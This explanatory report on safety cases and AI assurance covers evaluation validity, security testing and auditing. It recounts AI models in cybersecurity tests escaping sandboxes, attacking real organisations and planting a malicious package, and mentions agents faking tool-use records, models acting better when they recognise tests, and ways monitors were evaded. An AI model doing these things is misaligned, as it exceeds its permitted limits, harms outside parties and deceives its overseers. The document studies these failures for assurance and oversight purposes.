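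| Sub-claim C | Nurses call all but 10 of the patients with marked urgent messages in time | The pilot, in which they called all 767 in time |
| Side-claim | A patient can wait too long only if A, B or C is false | FMEA and STPA |
| Assumption | Patients will write next year much as they did in the test period | None |

The case looks complete, so the hospital asks a nurse and an outside engineer to look for flaws in it. The nurse discovers that the test messages came from a text-only export, which left out every message with a photograph. About 40 urgent messages a year are a picture of a wound with a few words such as "is this infected?", and the system marks none of them as urgent. This rebuts sub-claim B. The hospital responds by sending every message with a photograph, 3,000 a year, straight to the urgent queue.

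That repair adds about 50 minutes of work a day, which makes sub-claim C harder to support. The engineer then finds that the pilot ran with twice the usual number of nurses, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary week. It was also too short, because by the rule of three, 767 calls without a late one are still compatible with about 39 late calls a year. The hospital increases the rota from 8 to 12 hours of nursing time a day and repeats the pilot with that rota for sixteen weeks, long enough to cover about 3,000 urgent messages.

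The side-claim fails too, because a nurse can call on time and get no answer. The hospital adds sub-claim D, that nurses will fail to reach at most 10 such patients in time. To meet that limit, it adds a procedure of repeat calls and emergency contacts. It needs evidence for D from the new pilot, and it has to raise the limit in the top claim from 20 patients to 30. Someone with the authority to accept ten more delayed patients must agree to the new limit.

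The assumption remains open because nobody can test next winter's messages this summer. The hospital records it as an accepted doubt and promises to check a sample every month. By the end, the objections have led the hospital to change its website, rota and calling procedure. If it had only reworded the case, the patients with photographs would still be waiting.

### Safety cases for the most capable models

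*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that frontier developers use safety cases too, both to regulate themselves and to satisfy governments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three main types of argument: inability (the model cannot cause the harm), control (it could, but safeguards prevent it) and trustworthiness (it could, but can be trusted not to).

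Inability arguments came first because they need the least evidence about safeguards or the model's intentions. Barrett and colleagues work from a published template on cyber misuse. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two sub-claims are that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Such a case does not hold for long, because each more capable model makes both sub-claims harder to defend.

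A control argument can still hold as a model becomes more capable, but only if the safeguards work against people trying to get round them and, in some cases, against the model itself. Much of the evidence that they do comes from attack testing. A trustworthiness argument is the hardest to support because it depends on how the model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm and no reason to expect anyone to notice.

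*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates the shift from inability arguments to control arguments. It takes an inability case from Google DeepMind, adds control mechanisms at a company it calls RobotCorp, and lists the defeaters for each part. One defeater is that two claims rest on the same proxy evaluation, so they do not support the top claim independently. Another led the paper to withdraw a claim about equivalent oversight because no evidence supported the step. Some defeaters remain open, and the paper treats them as showing where the case needs more work.

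The paper also argues that many defeaters that would invalidate an inability case on its own matter less when control mechanisms support it. This is true only if the inability case and the controls don't fail together. A model that could hide its abilities from evaluators might also be able to hide its actions from a monitor, in which case the same defeater would undermine both.

Developers' published risk reports are usually looser than these templates. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage combined inability, control and trustworthiness arguments across several routes to harm. METR later objected to the company's February 2026 report on the grounds that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. This was in effect an undercutting defeater, because the survey results could be accurate and still not support the conclusion, and it is a good example of what an outside challenger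 adds. METR has also written its own risk report on AI use inside four developers, so the first draft of that argument came from outside the companies.

### What evaluations contribute, and what undermines them

Most of the evidence in a frontier safety case comes from evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation directly supports only a claim about the test, such as "the model completed none of the 40 tasks", but the safety case has to support a claim about the world, such as "the model cannot help an attacker". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect two kinds of validity that connect these claims. Construct validity means the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity means the result carries over to real use. They add that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether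 a company softened or withheld bad results.

Evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will probably report a failure, but a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Better tools, clearer instructions or further training can raise the user's chances further. Evaluators who report that a model "could not" do something should therefore state how many attempts they made, with what tools, and how much skilled work went into helping the model succeed.

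Test items can also leak into training data. If a model has trained on 60 of 200 questions and answers all of those correctly but only half of the rest, it will score 65% when its real ability is 50%. This error is conservative in an inability argument, because it makes the model look more capable than it is, but in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, leaked items make the model look safer than it is. An assessor can look for leaks by writing new items of similar difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new items.

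Test recognition is the hardest of these problems to fix. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and if a model behaves better when it recognises one, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real. It will misbehave in 1% of test runs and 10% of real uses. Running the same tests more times would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 10%.

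A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. To address this, evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, or compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the scenarios that look most like tests may also contain the most obvious temptations. Records of real use avoid the problem but come too late for a decision about release. Test recognition is an undercutting defeater for a trustworthiness argument, because it casts doubt on whether good scores are evidence of trustworthiness, and good scores alone cannot remove that doubt. It weakens a control argument less if the safeguards work even when the model tries to get round them, but evaluators then have to check that the model was trying to do so during the test.

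### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof shows that a program satisfies a mathematical specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs that nobody thought to test. For example, the hospital could prove that a simple rule running alongside the model marks every message containing the words "chest pain", which no number of test messages could establish as firmly.

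But the proof doesn't cover a patient who writes "pain in my chest". A program that marked every message would also satisfy the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who pointed out that mathematics can show at most that a program satisfies its specification. Whether the specification is useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a proof serves in the safety case only as evidence that this source code satisfies this specification. Other claims have to establish that the specification is the right one and that the tools can be trusted.

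AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. Models now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so it no longer matters whether an expert, a student or a model wrote the proof. A property that once took specialists months to prove may soon take little more than computing time. However, the program checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If a model writes the specification as well as the proof, a person still has to read the specification and consider what harmful behaviour it would allow.

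To prove that the hospital's model marks every urgent message, someone would have to define "urgent" mathematically for any message a patient might write. If nurses could do that, the hospital could turn the definition into a program and would not need the model. Proof is more useful for the programs around a model, such as one that delivers messages to the queue or one that limits which files an agent can open, because people can say exactly what those programs should do.

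### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look for evidence in its favour and neglect the rest. Leveson, who had advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, put this confirmation bias at the top of her objections to safety cases. She examined the subject in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her arguments in a post to an engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). In the post, she wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect and that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write them.

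She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge every kind of argument a company might make. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She noted that few objective studies had compared safety cases with other kinds of regulation, and that civil aviation had one of the best safety records without using safety cases. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. In a later message, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator.

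The best-known example of what she feared is the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, on 2 September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated how the case had missed the danger. According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the review's findings that the case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, and that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

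Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly mitigated. He also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance.

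Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases, although critics cite Nimrod as evidence against them. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter cases themselves and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted the cases renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would aim to manage risks rather than to show that the aircraft was safe. Nimrod shows that an independent adviser and a large budget are not enough to overcome a shared belief that a system is safe, but one disaster can't settle which kind of regulation works better.

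Others have questioned parts of Leveson's argument. Ladkin (2014), replying in the same discussion, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft would not suffer from the same bias. Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper, found that published North Sea data did not support one of its claims about offshore safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

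Leveson's preferred alternative is not yet available for frontier AI. Aircraft software has a detailed standard based on decades of experience, and Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent. Anyone writing rules would have to guess which steps make a model safe, and a company could follow them all without learning whether they had worked. Leveson's point about regulators' capacity is harder to answer, since few governments have enough specialists to examine the safety argument for a new model before its release.

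Bloomfield and Rushby try to guard against bias. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires those writing an assurance case to search systematically for defeaters and to record both the search and their answers. They may also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby consider external reviewers a good defence, but note that they usually become involved late and only occasionally.

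They also test whether evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. One measure they use, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of this ratio:

chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false

Suppose 90% of nurses would say they liked the message system if it were safe, and 80% would if it weren't. A nurse's approval is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the system is safe, which makes it almost worthless as evidence of safety. The test on 2,995 urgent messages is stronger evidence. A system that misses 1 in 2,000 has a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance, so the safer system is about 4.4 times as likely to pass. An author who wants the system to go ahead might include both results, but after doing this calculation would find it hard to present the survey as strong evidence.

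These measures address the concern about bias better than a promise to be objective does, but bias is still possible. The same people may choose weak defeaters and declare them resolved, or estimate the probabilities generously. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. The field still lacks the kind of comparison that Leveson asked for, between systems developed with these methods and similar systems developed without them.

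### Whether confidence can have a number

A manager who has to approve a system may reasonably ask how sure the people making the safety case are. The simplest way to answer is to estimate confidence in each part of the case and combine the estimates. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of its four sub-claims, and they are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. A more cautious method adds up the 5% doubt about each sub-claim, which gives 20% doubt in total and leaves 80% confidence.

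These methods soon give discouraging results as arguments get larger. Barrett and colleagues applied both to a fragment of the cyber misuse case that had only seven parts, and found that 95% confidence in its main claim required 99.3% confidence in every part. They thought that would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future. Bloomfield and Rushby also pointed out in 2024 that deleting part of the argument, along with its evidence, perversely raises the calculated confidence.

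More elaborate methods of quantifying confidence also have problems. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for the US space agency NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals. They found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice, and constructed cases in which many gave implausible results. In one example, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

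In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend their earlier methods for general use. Their new method combines confidence in sub-claims according to how the sub-claims are related. If two different kinds of test check for the same fault, the second can raise confidence, whereas the old methods would have lowered it. If sub-claims cover separate parts of a problem, the method takes a weighted average. It then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard-list example, 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confidence in the list give 76.5%, which is more plausible than 89.5%.

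Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confidence should not be calculated at all in the extreme version of the example. An argument with a side-claim that is almost certainly false is unsound, and they calculate confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it leaves the hardest decision, whether the argument is sound, to human judgement. Averages can also conceal a weak part. Graydon and Holloway noted that sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and that splitting the stronger one into ten smaller sub-claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived because confidence in the smaller sub-claims would normally be lower, but an author who wanted a better score might not lower it.

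Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) also found scepticism among practitioners that a nuanced assessment could be reduced to a number. Diemert and colleagues describe a simpler option, which is to count how many defeaters have been resolved. The hospital might report that it has resolved five out of six, written 5|6. This count is easy to check, but it gives a missing fire alarm the same weight as a spelling mistake, and authors can improve it by adding objections that are easy to resolve.

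The numbers are more useful for comparing options than as the probability that a system is safe. They can show which sub-claim most needs better evidence, or whether another month of testing would be worth its cost. They can also show how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

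Here P is confidence in the argument. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure of its repaired case and expects 30 delayed patients a year if the case is right, but 300 if it is wrong. Overall, it should expect 57 delayed patients a year, 30 of them from the 10% chance that the case is wrong. The hospital might then do more for its patients by limiting the damage from an error in the case than by cutting the 30 delays it already expects.

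## Testing security against attackers

The hospital's safety case depends on patients writing next year much as they did during the test. An attacker who wants to jump the queue, or flood it with false alarms, will instead look for wording that the test left out, remember what works and perhaps post it online. Evidence about security therefore has to show how hard it would be for a particular kind of attacker to succeed, and an error rate on ordinary messages doesn't measure that.

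### Why a low success rate gives little protection

Suppose that one kind of manipulated message earns a false urgent mark once in 1,000 tries. If an attacker sends 1,000 of them and each try is independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

If an attack works once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 tries is over 99%. A program can write and send the messages, so at one cent a try the first success would cost $10 on average.

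The calculation overstates the system's security, because attackers learn. Once a message has worked, the attacker can send it again and other people can copy it, so the success rate may rise from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 1 even though the system has not changed. If the supplier has sold the same version to 200 hospitals, the message will probably work in all of them.

Failed attacks are also weaker evidence of security than they seem. If a team of testers makes 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the success rate, but only for further attempts of the same kind by the same team. A better team might know a method that works half the time, and no number of failures by the first team would rule that out.

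### What to protect, and from whom

A security test starts with a list of what an attacker might want. If the system can also send patients a short acknowledgement, the hospital's list could look like this.

| What needs protecting | What an attacker might do | Who controls the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model | Copy them and search for weaknesses in private | The supplier |
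| Patients' data | Read messages, or get the system to reveal one patient's words to another | Both |
| The model's behaviour | Write a message that changes how the system ranks it | Mostly the supplier |
| Tools the model can use | Send patients false replies in the hospital's name | The hospital, which grants the permissions |

Organisations often lose track of the last item, because staff add permissions one at a time and seldom remove them. A developer that uses its own models internally has a much longer list. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company's reply of 24 August 2026 had not addressed which internal systems a compromised model could reach. An assessor would need to know this before deciding what to test.

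The hospital then describes the attacker's skill, budget, starting access and goal. It might claim that one person with ordinary programming skills, $1,000, a patient's account and no inside help cannot change another patient's place in the queue. Without those limits, testers could never settle the claim, because someone can always imagine a richer attacker.

When testers find a message that works, the supplier should repair the cause and not just block the wording. The testers then repeat the attack, try variations on it and check what the repair has broken. For example, a filter that rejects any message containing an instruction would also reject a patient's message saying "please mark this as urgent", so the hospital has to rerun its test for missed messages too. The cycle can stop only once testers have used the attacker's whole budget on the repaired version without success.

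### Penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties

Three common ways of organising the attack produce different kinds of report.

| | Penetration test | Red team exercise | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find as many usable weaknesses as possible in an agreed set of systems | Reach a goal, such as copying the weights, by any permitted route | Find any weakness within published rules, for a reward |
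| Who knows | Usually the defending staff | Often only a few managers | Everyone |
| What it can report | A list of weaknesses, with their severity and how to repair them | Whether the team reached the goal, by what route, and when the defenders noticed | Weaknesses that the organisers and their contractors had missed |
| What it leaves open | Routes outside the agreed systems | Every weakness the team did not need | How many people tried, and how hard |

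For AI models, "red teaming" also covers attempts to make a model misbehave, even without a break-in. A report should specify which kind of red teaming took place, since a model that resists manipulation may still run on a server with a weak password.

A bug bounty that receives few reports is particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic's programme, for instance, rewards a report only if it is detailed enough for the company to reproduce the problem. Such a rule saves staff from investigating vague reports, but it gives researchers no reason to report failed attempts. The organiser therefore learns about successful attacks but not how many attempts were made.

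### Effort to first success

Developers often publish the share of attacks that a system resisted, but this figure does not measure how much effort it takes to break the system. Suppose that two suppliers each report that 99.5% of 10,000 attacks failed. A student broke one system in ten minutes, while three specialists needed six weeks, about 720 hours of work in total, to find a method that worked against the other.

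The percentage also depends on which attacks the testers include. If 50 attacks out of 1,000 succeed, the system has resisted 95%. Adding 9,000 attacks that everyone knows will fail raises the figure to 99.5%.

The effort testers needed for their first successful attack is more useful because the hospital can compare it with the resources of the attacker described in its claim. A good report lists the testers' hours, skills, starting access and spending on computing, and the methods they tried. If they never succeeded, it also records when they gave up.

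The time one team takes to succeed can still be misleading, because it depends partly on luck. If teams have the same small chance of success in every hour and need 100 hours on average, one in ten will succeed within 11 hours and another one in ten will need more than 230. Several teams working separately give a better estimate, and the fastest team's result deserves the most attention, because an attacker can copy its route.

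### Graded security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop. It identifies 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights and recommends defences for each level.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
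| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company could check a claim to meet SL3 by hiring ten professionals for several months. It could hardly hire a team to imitate a billion-dollar operation, so a claim to meet SL5 has to rest mainly on an argument about which routes of attack its defences block. The levels cover only theft of the model weights, so a company at SL4 could still leak its customers' messages or run a model that anyone can manipulate.

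The budgets assumed for attackers date from 2024, and AI agents have since changed what attackers can do with the same money. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. If one person with agents can now do the work of ten, defences that once met SL3 may stop only SL2 attackers.

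The Common Criteria, an international standard that governments and buyers have used since the 1990s for products such as smart cards and firewalls, has separate scales for the thoroughness of an evaluation and the strength of the attacker, which RAND's scale combines. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, from basic tests of its functions at level 1 to a formally verified design at level 7. On the attacker scale, evaluators score the effort an attack needs to succeed by giving it points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires.

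A certificate's value depends on the "security target", the document in which the developer states what the product protects and under what assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, against a profile that assumed cooperative users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate but of little use to anyone who connected the computer to the internet. It also applied to only one version in one configuration, and this limit matters more for AI systems that are updated often.

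The European standard for AI cybersecurity, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI published in January 2026, has no grades. Its 13 baseline principles cover a system from design to disposal and address attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or hiding instructions in material that a model will read. Developers must test the security of their systems before release, but the standard does not specify how strong an attacker a system must withstand, so two suppliers could both follow it after very different tests.

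### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave untested

Suppliers are more likely to offer the hospital a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate than a red team's findings. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a system for managing information security, including assessing risks, choosing controls and checking them.

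Both schemes can reveal neglect. If the supplier promises to remove a departing employee's access within a day, an auditor can take a sample of former employees and compare the dates they left with the dates they lost access. But the auditor doesn't try to break in, and neither scheme specifies what kind of attacker the company must be able to stop. An auditor may check that a penetration test took place and that the company dealt with its findings, but the company decides how difficult the test is. Neither scheme requires anyone to find out whether a patient's message can manipulate the model. Some providers now offer SOC 2 jointly with AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents.

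The other gap is scope, because a company chooses which products and offices its certificate covers. A SOC 2 report can use the "carve-out" method, in which the company names an outside supplier it relies on but the auditor does not examine that supplier's controls. A hospital that reads only the opinion on the first page could miss that the report excludes the company storing its patients' messages.

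### The Cathedral intrusion

An intrusion in October 2026 showed that a supplier's software can expose a company to attack. Cathedral, a security company founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models.

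Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers had seen business contacts and basic account records for some customers, but no conversations with its models, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company said it had flagged some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day.

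Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the intrusion meant, according to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026). Cathedral saw a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the bug bounty rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to the minimum. Both have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic sells the models. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read the draft for the *Washington Post*. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he called the problem common and difficult.

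The published facts show that Anthropic's business systems could not withstand a small, skilled team with AI agents. They don't show whether its model weights could. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but it limited its own access and so did not test how far it could go.

The 12-hour figure also depends on when the count begins, because Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Those failed attempts are mildly reassuring about that software. But an attacker needs only the easier route, and an employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional business software.

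Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how unusual the weakness was. The argument over rules could also discourage the next team from reporting what it finds. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith researchers who follow established practices. That would help only if the rules made clear in advance whether a company's suppliers were in scope. A company cannot by itself authorize attacks on software that somebody else runs.

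### Security tests that reached real systems

Security tests can also cause harm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, which would be an excellent rate in a reliability report.

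Anthropic's models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular, had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that, unlike OpenAI's models, they did not need an unknown flaw to get online. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

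In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident. Its first search had missed a set of runs, which staff came across while gathering records for METR's outside review. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
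- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

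The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. The incidents shared a supplier, which supports that reading, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four. But this is not the whole explanation, because in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately connected it.

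### Containing the next test

Testers remove a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, so the test environment has to provide the protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration. The company now asks outside testers to have several layers.

The environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before the evaluation, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, because OpenAI's case showed that a correctly configured environment can still have an unknown flaw. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because two of the models turned to the internet after failing to reach their intended targets.

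Every set of instructions should state which systems and actions are allowed, as rules rather than descriptions. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and finds a working connection, it will treat either the statement as false or the connection as fake. The rule "Do not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because a model that goes online has broken a rule.

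A monitor should watch the run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds. It needs access to the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the three main incidents, those that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's behaviour because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about, which are easier to catch than new ones.

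More isolation makes a test less realistic, and some abilities only show up on a live network. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with each tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. The hospital also has to trade realism against isolation, on a smaller scale. Attacking the live queue would show whether nurses notice a flood of false alarms, but real patients would have to wait behind the false alarms. The hospital could instead give the testers a copy of the system, filled with invented messages and cut off from the clinic's phones, and run a separate drill for the nurses on a day with extra staff.

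## Carrying out an audit and getting the access it needs

The supplier of the hospital's message system promises that before every software change, staff will rerun the full test for missed messages and two managers will sign the result. Checking whether the supplier keeps this promise takes an audit, because testing or attacking version 3.2 can't show what people did before hundreds of earlier changes. Suppose the 200 hospitals using the system jointly hire an outside auditor and the supplier agrees to cooperate.

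### Terms, materiality and controls

The auditor and the supplier first write down the claim being audited, the period covered, the records and people the auditor may see, and who will receive the report. They also need a rule for unexpected requests, because auditors often discover which records matter only after reading the first ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer grant every such request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the auditor.

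Next, the auditor learns how the organisation works in practice. One good method is to follow a single change from the engineer's first edit to the nurse's screen, noting each point where it could have skipped the test. At the supplier, the auditor might find that new versions of the model go through the release procedure, but that a technician can, without asking anyone, change the score at which a message counts as urgent.

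The auditor then decides which errors would be material, meaning that they could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the report. The hospital's limit is fewer than 10 missed urgent messages a year. If the supplier reported 6 misses when there were 8, the hospital would probably do nothing differently, but if the supplier reported 9 when there were 11, an error of the same size would make the claim to meet the limit false. Small errors can also be material in combination. With 6 misses reported, lost logs and wrongly graded messages could each hide 2 more and bring the total to 10, so the auditor has to look for errors smaller than one that would be material alone.

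Some errors are material whatever their size. If a manager deleted one missed message from the log, the auditor would have to doubt the rest of it. Percentages can also mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its models broke into Hugging Face.

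A control is any step meant to prevent or catch an error. Auditors first check whether each control is well designed and then whether it operates as intended, since there is little point in checking whether people follow a procedure that wouldn't work. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found both kinds of fault. The design was flawed because the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing one setting was enough to change the label. The control also wasn't operating as Anthropic intended, because a bug made the monitor miss calls to subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands part of its work.

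### What a sample of 59 decisions can show

The supplier made 400 release decisions last year. The auditor draws 59 at random and asks for the test result and both signatures for each. If 5% of all release decisions had breached the procedure, the chance of finding no breach in the sample would be:

0.95^59 = 4.8%

If a sample of 59 decisions contains no breaches, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. There could still be up to about 18 breaches among the 400 decisions. An auditor who wants to be able to reach the same conclusion with one breach in the sample has to plan to test 93 decisions from the start.

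An auditor learns little about rare kinds of decision from a random sample. If 12 of the 400 were emergency releases, made at night to fix a fault, the sample would have about a one in seven chance of including none of them. A tired engineer is most likely to skip the test in these releases, so the auditor should examine all 12.

The sample also can't include a change that nobody recorded, so the auditor should work in the other direction too, picking changes from the logs of the servers that run the system and looking for the decision behind each. Even a complete set of signatures doesn't prove that a control worked. For example, if one manager approved 30 test results in four minutes, the control did not operate in any useful sense.

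Records made by AI agents need further checks, because the agents may have altered them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues report that the two groups estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained techniques for faking the record of which tools an agent had used.

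### Repeating tests, interviewing staff and reaching a conclusion

Repeating some of the developer's tests shows whether it reported the results correctly, and is one difference between AAL-2 and AAL-1. Suppose the auditor reruns 300 of the supplier's 2,995 urgent test messages and gets the recorded result every time. By the rule of three, fewer than 1% of the recorded results are likely to be wrong. That could still mean about 30 wrong results, and three hidden misses would be enough to make the claim false. Since a computer can rerun all the messages quickly, the auditor should rerun them all. Sampling makes more sense for tests that each take days of skilled work. In either case, a rerun omits whatever the original test omitted, such as messages with photographs, so the auditor also needs some new cases.

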